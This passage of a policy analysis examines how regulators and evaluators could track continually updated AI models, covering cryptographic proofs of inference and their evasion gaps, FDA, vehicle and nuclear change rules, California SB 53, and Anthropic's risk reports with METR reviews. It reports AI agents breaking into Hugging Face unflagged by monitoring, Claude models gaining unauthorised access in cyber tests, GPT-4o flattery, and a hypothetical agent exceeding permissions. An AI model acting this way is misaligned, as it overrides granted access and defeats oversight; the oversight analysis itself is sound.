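A provider can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing any part of the file produces a different code. The host Replicate identifies each version it serves by a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash of the version they tested, and customers can request that version later.

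This makes it practical to compare a current model with its original, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they asked for. A signed statement from the provider would have the same weakness. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that the company signing it is the one whose honesty is in question.

The hash also has to cover more than the model's weights. Lim and Yong (2026) argue in *Seal, Then Sample* that a registry of models should also record the tokenizer version, the rules for choosing tokens and the software that runs the model. To cover the Grok incidents of 2025, the registry would have had to include the system prompt too.

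A provider could record every new hash in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. A regulator could then count how many versions had been in service since the last evaluation. The log would not show how much each version differed from the one before, because a hash changes as completely after a tiny update as after a total replacement.

### Attestation by the chip

Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust the provider. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that even its operator can't easily inspect or alter. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the one recorded in the evaluation.

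The protection reduces speed only slightly. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the loss shrank as the chips handled longer inputs and more requests at once. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of only about 1–3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration. With standard software the loss was 30–40%, so a provider that switched the protection on without careful configuration could see a much larger slowdown.

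Song objects that attestation shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer. A stolen key, a fault in the chip's built-in software or a leak of information through the chip's physical behaviour could defeat attestation. The scheme also doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, a limitation for providers such as Anthropic, which was serving Claude on three kinds of hardware in 2025.

If the chip measured only what it had loaded at the start, its signature would describe an old version after the next update. The provider would need a new attestation each time it loaded new weights, which adds a practical problem when updates are frequent.

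Another option is to record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and can detect a change of model, prompt or precision. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, summarises a similar method that detects compression to 4 bits almost perfectly from two output tokens. A checker needs the weights and the full prompt to use such fingerprints, so they would be less suitable for an ordinary customer than for a government institute that holds a copy of the model.

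### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, without requiring trust in the provider or the chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that matches only one set of weights. For each answer, it generates a proof that those weights produced the answer from the prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, checking it reveals nothing else about the weights.

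Until recently such proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that works on a model with about 400 billion weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model and help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

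*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another system from the same month and compares it with FlashProve. The table also includes Lim and Yong's method, which proves only a sample of the calculation, and an older system, zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The tests used different hardware and text lengths, so the times are not directly comparable.

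| System | Weights in the model | Time to produce proofs | Size of a proof | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | The whole calculation |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | Every token of the reply |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | 18.8 MB | One token by default |
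| Lim and Yong's method | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for one run | 4.34 MiB | 5 of 163 parts of the calculation |

Generating a proof still takes much more computation than generating the answer. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

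A regulator would need proofs for only a sample of answers. If it checked one request in 1,000 and each proof took 50 times as much computation as the answer, the provider's total computation would rise by about 5%. The provider would have to answer before it learned which requests the regulator had picked. Otherwise, it could use the approved model only for those. A secret update that reached every user would then fail the first check. Substitution on a small share of requests is harder to catch. If a provider swapped the model on 1% of them, 100 random checks would miss it 37% of the time.

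### Proving an approximation

Sable and FlashProve both prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results on different runs. The proof describes what users receive only if the provider serves that version. On a standard set of texts, Sable's whole-number model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Evaluators would have to test the whole-number version, because results for the original might not apply to it.

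Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge either. About 19,000 of them would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so Solberg intends the current system for open models. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights.

Song tries to avoid the whole-number version by checking random parts of the provider's normal calculation and allowing for rounding errors. Unlike a hash of the weights, the commitment also covers hidden system prompts, but it doesn't cover separate safety classifiers. So far the system has produced such a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights, in about 450 seconds.

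The default settings let a provider get just under half of the calculation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song chose this 50% limit to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, which would usually alter most of the calculation. A company that retrained only a third of the model's layers might pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation.

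Lim and Yong's method has a similar gap. It always checks the parts of the calculation next to the prompt and the answer, and in the test it chose three of the other 161 at random. If only one of those 161 was false, a check would find it 1.9% of the time, and it would take 37 independent checks to have an even chance of finding it. A provider that ran retrained weights would be caught by almost any sample, because nearly every part would be wrong. But a provider willing to do extra computation might also run the approved model and falsify a single step to get the answer it wanted.

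### Connecting the proof to the evaluation

Lim and Yong point out that a commitment identifies particular weights, not the name a company sells them under. To complete the chain of custody, the evaluators would have to publish the commitment for the version they tested, and customers or regulators would have to check answers against that commitment.

If a model changes every few hours, the provider would need a new commitment for every version. Each version could have valid proofs even if evaluators had tested only the first. A regulator could then tell exactly when the provider stopped serving the evaluated model, but would still need to test later versions against the original to find out how much the model's behaviour had changed.

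## Approving the update process in advance

If a developer updates its model every few hours, a regulator can't review each version before release. The regulator could instead review the process once and approve the kinds of update the developer will make, the tests each update must pass and the limits it must stay within. Updates within those limits would need no new review. Regulators of medical devices, cars and nuclear plants already work in roughly this way.

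### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including AI software, before companies can sell them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Manufacturers normally have to apply again before making a significant change.

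Since December 2022, federal law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The main guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025 and still lists as final. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan risks seizure of its products or a court injunction.

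The first of a plan's three parts is the description of modifications, where the manufacturer lists each change and the performance it expects. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data to improve accuracy or accepting images from another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it will update the device and whether updates will install automatically. The FDA will consider automatic updates, even continuous ones, but suggests that manufacturers set explicit boundaries for them.

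The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the model's developers. If an update fails because of the plan itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect.

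The FDA also asks manufacturers to test each new version against both the original device and the last modified one, which is close to Feng and colleagues' rule against creep.

The baseline can still move. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has an approved plan for changes, the manufacturer of a new device must compare it with the version from before any planned changes. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, manufacturers can use that version for the comparison instead. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine the planned changes that led to it.

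One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows the limits of a plan. A program in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. After retraining, the manufacturer notices that the program can also predict instability before it starts, and wants to advertise this. The plan doesn't cover prediction, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

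### How manufacturers have used the plans

Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher rate for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), probably because it used a different list.

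The numbers are low despite official support. The FDA recently refused to waive its usual review for software that helps radiologists detect disease, and reaffirmed change control plans as its preferred way to handle updates, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. Dabek and colleagues suspect that as yet unidentified barriers are keeping the numbers low.

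They also looked for four elements in each plan: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a scheme for notifying users. They found all four for 72% of the plans. The rest may have included the missing elements in confidential documents, but doctors and patients couldn't have checked.

In 2024 the FDA authorised Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. Its maker, IMVARIA, then used the program's update plan to make one pre-specified change, letting it consider a patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and the original identified 34. The new version correctly cleared 191 of the 217 patients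 without the disease, and the original cleared 188.

These differences are too small to establish that the new version is better, but the plan required only that it be no more than ten percentage points worse on either measure, and the data ruled out a loss that large. Ten points is a generous margin for a program that originally found 41% of cases. The plan also required each version to meet the original study's targets, which included a sensitivity above 30%, so a series of updates couldn't lower sensitivity indefinitely.

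Several of the researchers work for IMVARIA, and they tested both versions on the patients from the study that supported the original authorisation. None of these studies measured whether, over several years of updates, devices with plans stay safer than devices without them.

### Certifying a carmaker's update system

Carmakers can send new software to vehicles already on the road. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulates these updates under *UN Regulation No 156*, which came into force in January 2021. An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for planning, testing, recording and delivering updates. It then assesses each vehicle type separately. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the manufacturer must be able to prove at any time which software runs on which vehicle type and whether an update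 affects that type's approval.

The manufacturer makes the first decision about each update. If the update doesn't affect anything the authority approved, such as the steering or brakes, the manufacturer can release it. Otherwise the update has to go back to the authority.

The manufacturer must give each version of software that matters for approval its own identification number, which an inspector can read from the vehicle. UL Solutions, a testing company, gives the example of steering software, whose number would begin with RX79 because UN Regulation 79 covers steering. If an update fails or stops partway, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state.

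Like a log of hashes, these numbers would show how many versions there had been but not how much they differed, and the manufacturer could judge each update too small to matter. An audited process makes it more likely that someone considers whether each update matters, and it leaves a record that an authority can check later.

An authority may also have to revisit the process itself. UN officials have been preparing a new series of amendments to the regulation, and manufacturers may have to change their management systems to comply, according to a September 2025 proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

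### Changes at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a nuclear plant based partly on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen and how its equipment would respond. The rule 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) lets the operator change the plant or its procedures without NRC approval unless the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria.

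Four of the criteria cover more than a "minimal" increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two cover the possibility of a type of accident the report doesn't consider, or of a malfunction with a new kind of result. The others cover changes to the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the report's methods of analysis.

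The operator applies these criteria itself. It must write down why each change didn't need approval, keep the records of changes to the plant until its licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

When assessing a new change, the operator treats the safety report as already including earlier changes. Each change is therefore compared with the plant as it now stands, so many minimal increases could add up. In 1999, NRC staff explained how they would limit this accumulation for the consequences of an accident. An increase in consequences would be minimal if it took up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit, and stayed within a further guideline for that type of accident.

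Suppose the limit is 100 units of radiation and the calculated dose is 20. The first change can add 8 units, a tenth of the gap of 80. The next can add 7.2, a tenth of the remaining 72. After n such changes the dose is

100 − 80 × 0.9ⁿ

which is about 72 after ten changes. The dose never reaches 100, but it has more than tripled without anyone asking for approval, unless the further guideline stopped it sooner. An NRC advisory committee wanted a clearer justification for the 10% figure and an explanation of how the NRC would manage incremental changes.

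In June 2026 the NRC endorsed an industry method that operators can use instead of the eight criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

### Exemptions in EU and Colorado law

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. If the provider determined a change to the system or its performance at the first conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation, the change is not a substantial modification and needs no new assessment.

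The provider has to specify the effect on performance as well as the method of retraining. In the earlier example, a hiring tool's accuracy gap between men and women widens by half a percentage point a month. If the provider had declared that monthly retraining would keep any increase in the gap below two points, the exemption would stop applying at the fourth update. A provider that had declared only that accuracy "may vary" could try to claim the exemption for all twelve updates.

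The FDA would probably reject a plan that vague, but under the AI Act a hiring tool's provider normally carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outside body has to approve the declared changes beforehand. The exemption has no practical effect until the delayed high-risk duties begin.

Colorado's 2024 AI act had a nearly identical exemption. A company using a high-risk system would have had to reassess the system's impact after an "intentional and substantial modification". A change from continued learning wouldn't have counted if the company had predetermined it in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation covered it.

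That act will never take effect, because Colorado's governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no exemption for continued learning, but it requires much less. A developer must notify the companies that use its system of any "material update", which can include a change to the model's weights or default settings. An update is material if the developer knows, or should know, that it will probably have a material effect on the system's outputs, performance or stated use. The developer must also keep records, including version numbers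 and changelogs, for at least three years.

Colorado has therefore replaced advance planning with notice after the fact. The developer considers each update separately, so a series of immaterial updates may not require any notice. An investigator could at least use the changelogs to reconstruct what happened.

### A plan for a model updated every day

Suppose a developer retrains a general-purpose assistant each day on its users' reactions, much as Cursor did with Composer. A plan for this model could combine the FDA's three parts with elements of the other two regimes.

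In its plan, the developer would specify the data it collects, the behaviours it rewards and how much one day's training may change the model. New rewards, new tools and weaker safety classifiers would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

The protocol would require every version to pass automated tests before release, under a statistical rule that limits gradual drift. An outside body would keep some of the test prompts secret so that the developer couldn't train on them. The developer would log a hash to identify each version, as carmakers do with version numbers, and keep the last good version ready to restore.

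The impact assessment would estimate the combined effect of a month or more of updates. As at a nuclear plant, any sign of a type of failure the original evaluation hadn't considered would suspend the plan until the regulator had reviewed the problem.

The NRC's 10% allowance would work badly here because it applies to the remaining margin, which shrinks with each update that uses it. If the model complied with 2% of harmful requests and the limit was 5%, the first update could add 0.3 percentage points. After 20 updates that each used the full allowance, the next could add less than 0.04 points, which is far too small to measure in a day. A fixed limit on the total change from the original model would be more practical.

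The table applies this plan to incidents from earlier sections.

| Incident | How the plan would treat it |
|---|---|
| Composer learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits | Within the plan, until the share of responses with edits fell below a limit |
| OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings | Outside the plan, because the reward was new |
| Anthropic told Claude Code to give shorter answers | Within the plan only if it listed prompt changes and the coding tests detected no decline |
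| Someone changed Grok's prompt without permission | A breach of the plan |
| Anthropic's servers misdirected requests | Not a planned change, so only monitoring could reveal it |

The plan would have required OpenAI to get approval for the new reward, but a reviewer might have approved it because the main tests looked good. In the Composer case, the limit would have helped only if someone had thought to include the share of responses with edits.

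### Unforeseen uses and failures

A plan covers only the changes and tests that someone thought of. That is reasonable for a program that reads lung scans, which has one purpose and two main measures of success. A general-purpose model has many uses, and an approved kind of training on one subject could cause failures on another that nobody had listed, as in Betley and colleagues' experiments.

The FDA's record partly supports this objection. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, none of which used generative AI. The paper suggests that the agency may lack the tools to evaluate generative AI devices. Most of the authorised devices use fixed algorithms.

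Regulators could approve limits on a system's results instead of a list of changes. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes that regulators of clinical AI require continuing proof that a system's errors and worst-case risks stay within set bounds. They would review a system more often the closer it came to those bounds. They wouldn't have to predict how the model might change, but they would still have to choose what to measure, and they would not have detected GPT-4o's flattery by limiting wrong diagnoses.

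The nuclear rule handles surprises better because a possible accident of a new type requires approval even if nobody can say how likely it is. The operator still has to recognise the possibility, but it can check against a detailed safety report. AI developers have a much less complete list of what can go wrong, and they may have less reason to look for new risks. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the manufacturer reported the program's new ability because it wanted to advertise it, but a developer whose model had become better at cyberattacks would not have that incentive.

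Developers may also use AI to decide which updates to keep. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models that act as judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggested that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests on modified devices and asked how to evaluate an AI supervisor, but it did not specify what evidence an update chosen by an AI judge would need. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each of these updates. Such an evaluation is feasible for an occasional update to a medical device, but not for a new version every day.

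A more modest reply is to limit the plan to changes whose effects are fairly easy to bound, such as small daily updates to coding behaviour, and send everything else to ordinary review. This would free reviewers to focus on new abilities and rewards. Periodic full evaluations would still be necessary, because the daily tests could miss a slow change in something they don't measure.

Such a plan is attractive to a company only if the alternative is worse. Device manufacturers can accept the FDA's conditions to avoid applying again for each significant change, yet few have done so. The AI Act and the California and New York laws don't require a developer to get a regulator's approval before it updates a general-purpose model, so developers would have little to gain from an exemption. To get developers to adopt these plans, lawmakers would have to either require approval for such updates or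 make the plans compulsory.

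## Duties tied to the calendar or to the developer

A change plan still relies on someone to decide whether an update falls within it. Event-free oversight ties a company's duties to the calendar or to the kind of company it is, so they apply even if no one notices a change. This is especially useful for models that a company uses only internally, because there is no release to trigger a duty.

### California's summaries of internal use

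A company can use a model, retrain it and connect it to its own systems for months before any customer sees it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and gives the Office in writing.

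This duty doesn't depend on a release or a substantial modification, but it covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify how often a developer must assess its models or which version it must test. A company that tested a model in January and retrained it in February could apparently summarise the January assessment in April.

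Each large developer must follow a safety framework that also covers the risks of internal use, but a vague framework would offer little protection. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

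The public won't see the summaries. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to send one, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

Companies often run models internally without the safeguards they use for the public. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

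Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is standard for such tests.

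Outsiders have also begun to examine, on fixed dates, how companies use AI internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March, regardless of what the companies released in that time.

### Which models Anthropic's risk reports cover

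Anthropic began its public risk reports with a pilot in October 2025 and now promises one every three to six months. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic has since changed how it defines the models a report covers.

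| Report | Models covered | Treatment of a model updated later |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models within a stated scope | Covered while it stays within the scope |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Covered unless it becomes more capable than Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Models as they stood on 15 July 2026 | Waits for the next report or a separate analysis |

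METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the pilot's scope let Anthropic apply its conclusion to models it had not yet built. The February report's scope was limited by capability, so it excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But if a series of updates had made Opus 4.6 refuse fewer harmful requests without making it more capable, the February report would still have covered it on the basis of evidence from the earlier version.

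A fixed coverage date avoids that problem, but the report can be out of date when it appears. Anthropic published the August report 30 days after the coverage date, and it released Claude Opus 5 after that date. The report did cover unreleased models, which a rule tied to releases would have missed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one of them, Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use although it was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

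Regular reports also show how a company's view of the risk changes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its safety classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. That is longer than the maximum interval between reports, so a reporting schedule can make a company look for problems without ensuring that it finds them.

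Ratings in successive reports can be hard to compare if the developer changes its standards between them and doesn't also apply the old ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists changes since February to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A rating can therefore stay the same even though the standard has changed.

### METR's reviews

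Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

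The conclusion that the risk is low depends mainly on limited capabilities, so it could soon stop being valid. Updates usually make models more capable, and each gain weakens that conclusion. A later report would need stronger evidence about safeguards or alignment to reach the same conclusion.

A METR team with much more access reviewed Anthropic's section on automated AI research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The team agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. By then, Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

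METR reviewed the February report and criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. A threshold set at full automation would miss this gradual change, however often Anthropic reported.

### The objection that fixed dates ignore risk

Developers can object that a fixed date has nothing to do with risk. A company would have to report after a quarter in which little changed, but might not have to report for weeks after a large jump in capability. Frequent reporting can also make each report less thorough, as Anthropic found with its tests in 2024.

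This is a good argument against relying on dates alone. But under a purely risk-based rule, someone has to notice the risk before the duty begins, and Anthropic's classifier gap shows how long that can take. A regulator could set fixed dates but vary the work required. If a standard set of tests showed little change from the originally evaluated model, a short report would be enough, while a larger change would require a full assessment. The EU code's six-month updates, with their exceptions for models that are unchanged or safe enough, are a rough version of this.

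### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base duties on characteristics of the developer. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were working at the frontier.

At regular intervals, a covered company might have to disclose whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. Between those dates, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially or add serious risk. The duty to disclose would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new kind of training.

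If duties were tied to the calendar or to the developer, nobody would have to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. The developer in the earlier example, which made twelve monthly updates, could not avoid the regular disclosure by calling each update minor. Splitting one training run into five wouldn't help either, because the duty doesn't depend on the size of a run.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, which works because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, and a model that its developer keeps changing is more like the financial product than the drug.

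Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might protect a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish an internal safety body. It might also combine a capable agent with a weaker model that can provide restricted facts about biological weapons. Tests of either model alone could miss the danger.

The duty to disclose major decisions still depends on a trigger, and the company would probably be the first to judge which decisions are major. Gradual drift may involve no such decision, so the regular disclosure would have to reveal it.

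SB 53 already applies some of its duties to developers, but it combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. Suppose a company has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, spends $3 billion a year on AI research and has $100 million in annual revenue. It would fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, but California wouldn't require it to send summaries of internal use, because its revenue is below $500 million.

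### Small companies, discretion and missing detail

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that in other fields, courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

Capable small companies are a harder problem. A company can start with an openly available model, as Cursor did with Kimi, and avoid most of the cost of building one. If dangerous abilities became cheap to develop, a $1 billion threshold would exclude many of the developers that had them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, and that society would need to invest heavily in protecting critical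 infrastructure.

Their proposal also leaves a lot of discretion to whoever specifies the duties. They describe a range from disclosure to the constant inspection nuclear plants face, without choosing a point on it. An intermediate duty might be to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the company's board. Broad discretion causes problems for both sides. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing model releases on unspecified criteria. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI makes the opposite complaint about legislation, that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

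Lawmakers could limit this discretion by writing the reporting dates, required tests and grounds for intervention into the statute. The question is becoming practical. According to CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the AI industry and the administration may soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms.

Another criticism is that the proposal has little technical content, since it doesn't specify how to measure a dangerous tendency or how large a capability gain must be to count as substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that any rule would face these problems, whereas the problem of defining a new model comes from how lawmakers have written the triggers. That is a fair defence of the proposal's structure, but a regulator would still need tests and a baseline to detect creep.

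### Auditors with continuing access

An evaluator who works inside a company could examine versions that exist only between reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks. It wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially independent of it.

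Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are particularly important for detecting gradual change, because an evaluator who asks different questions each month can't tell whether different results come from the model or the questions.

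An early trial produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose when a finding depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

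Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's interpretation, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with the legal right to see the full evidence could reduce this problem without making trade secrets public. METR's access also depends on Anthropic's continued consent, although leading companies have pledged in an accord with the White House to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

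### Keeping a safety case up to date

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's September proposal for frontier reinforcement learning runs would require similar documentation. Anthropic's August report already follows much of this structure, since its misalignment section lists eight numbered claims and the evidence for them.

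Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that its training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced severe misalignment it doesn't know about. It also argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment.

More training could undermine the claims about capabilities and training, while a fault in the monitoring could undermine the claim about safeguards even if the weights stayed the same. A developer could link each claim to the tests that support it and, after an update, repeat only the tests for the claims it affects. It would still need to keep the original pass marks, because rewriting each claim to fit the latest results would keep the safety case current but could allow the same creep as a moving baseline.

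Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science is ready for outsiders to audit safety cases. AI companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that someone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could get, even over the next few months. Updating a safety case more often wouldn't solve that problem, but publishing the evidence would let other researchers test and improve the methods.

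### A drift that begins the day after a report

Suppose a company uses a coding agent internally and sends the state its quarterly summary on day 0. The agent exceeds its permissions on 0.2% of tasks. Daily updates then raise that rate by 0.02 percentage points a day, so it reaches the company's 1% limit on day 40. The company doesn't plan to release the model until day 200. The table shows when each arrangement would probably reveal the drift if the tests measure this behaviour.

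| Arrangement | When it reveals the drift | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Test at release | Day 200 | The company, and the public if it publishes the result |
| SB 53 summary every three months | Day 91 | A few state officials |
| SB 53 summary on a six-month schedule | Day 182 | A few state officials |
| Public risk report every six months | Day 182 | The public |
| Quarterly disclosure by a covered developer | Day 91 | The public or a regulator |
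| Safety case with a weekly check against the 1% limit | Day 42 | The company |
| Evaluators with continuing access | About day 21 to day 28 | The evaluators and the company |

The dates for the periodic reports are based on the company testing a recent version. If it tested the agent four weeks before the day 91 summary, it would find a rate of about 1.5%, already over the limit. If it reused the assessment behind the day 0 summary, it would find nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's duty to disclose major decisions wouldn't lead to an earlier report, because nobody decided to make the agent exceed its permissions.

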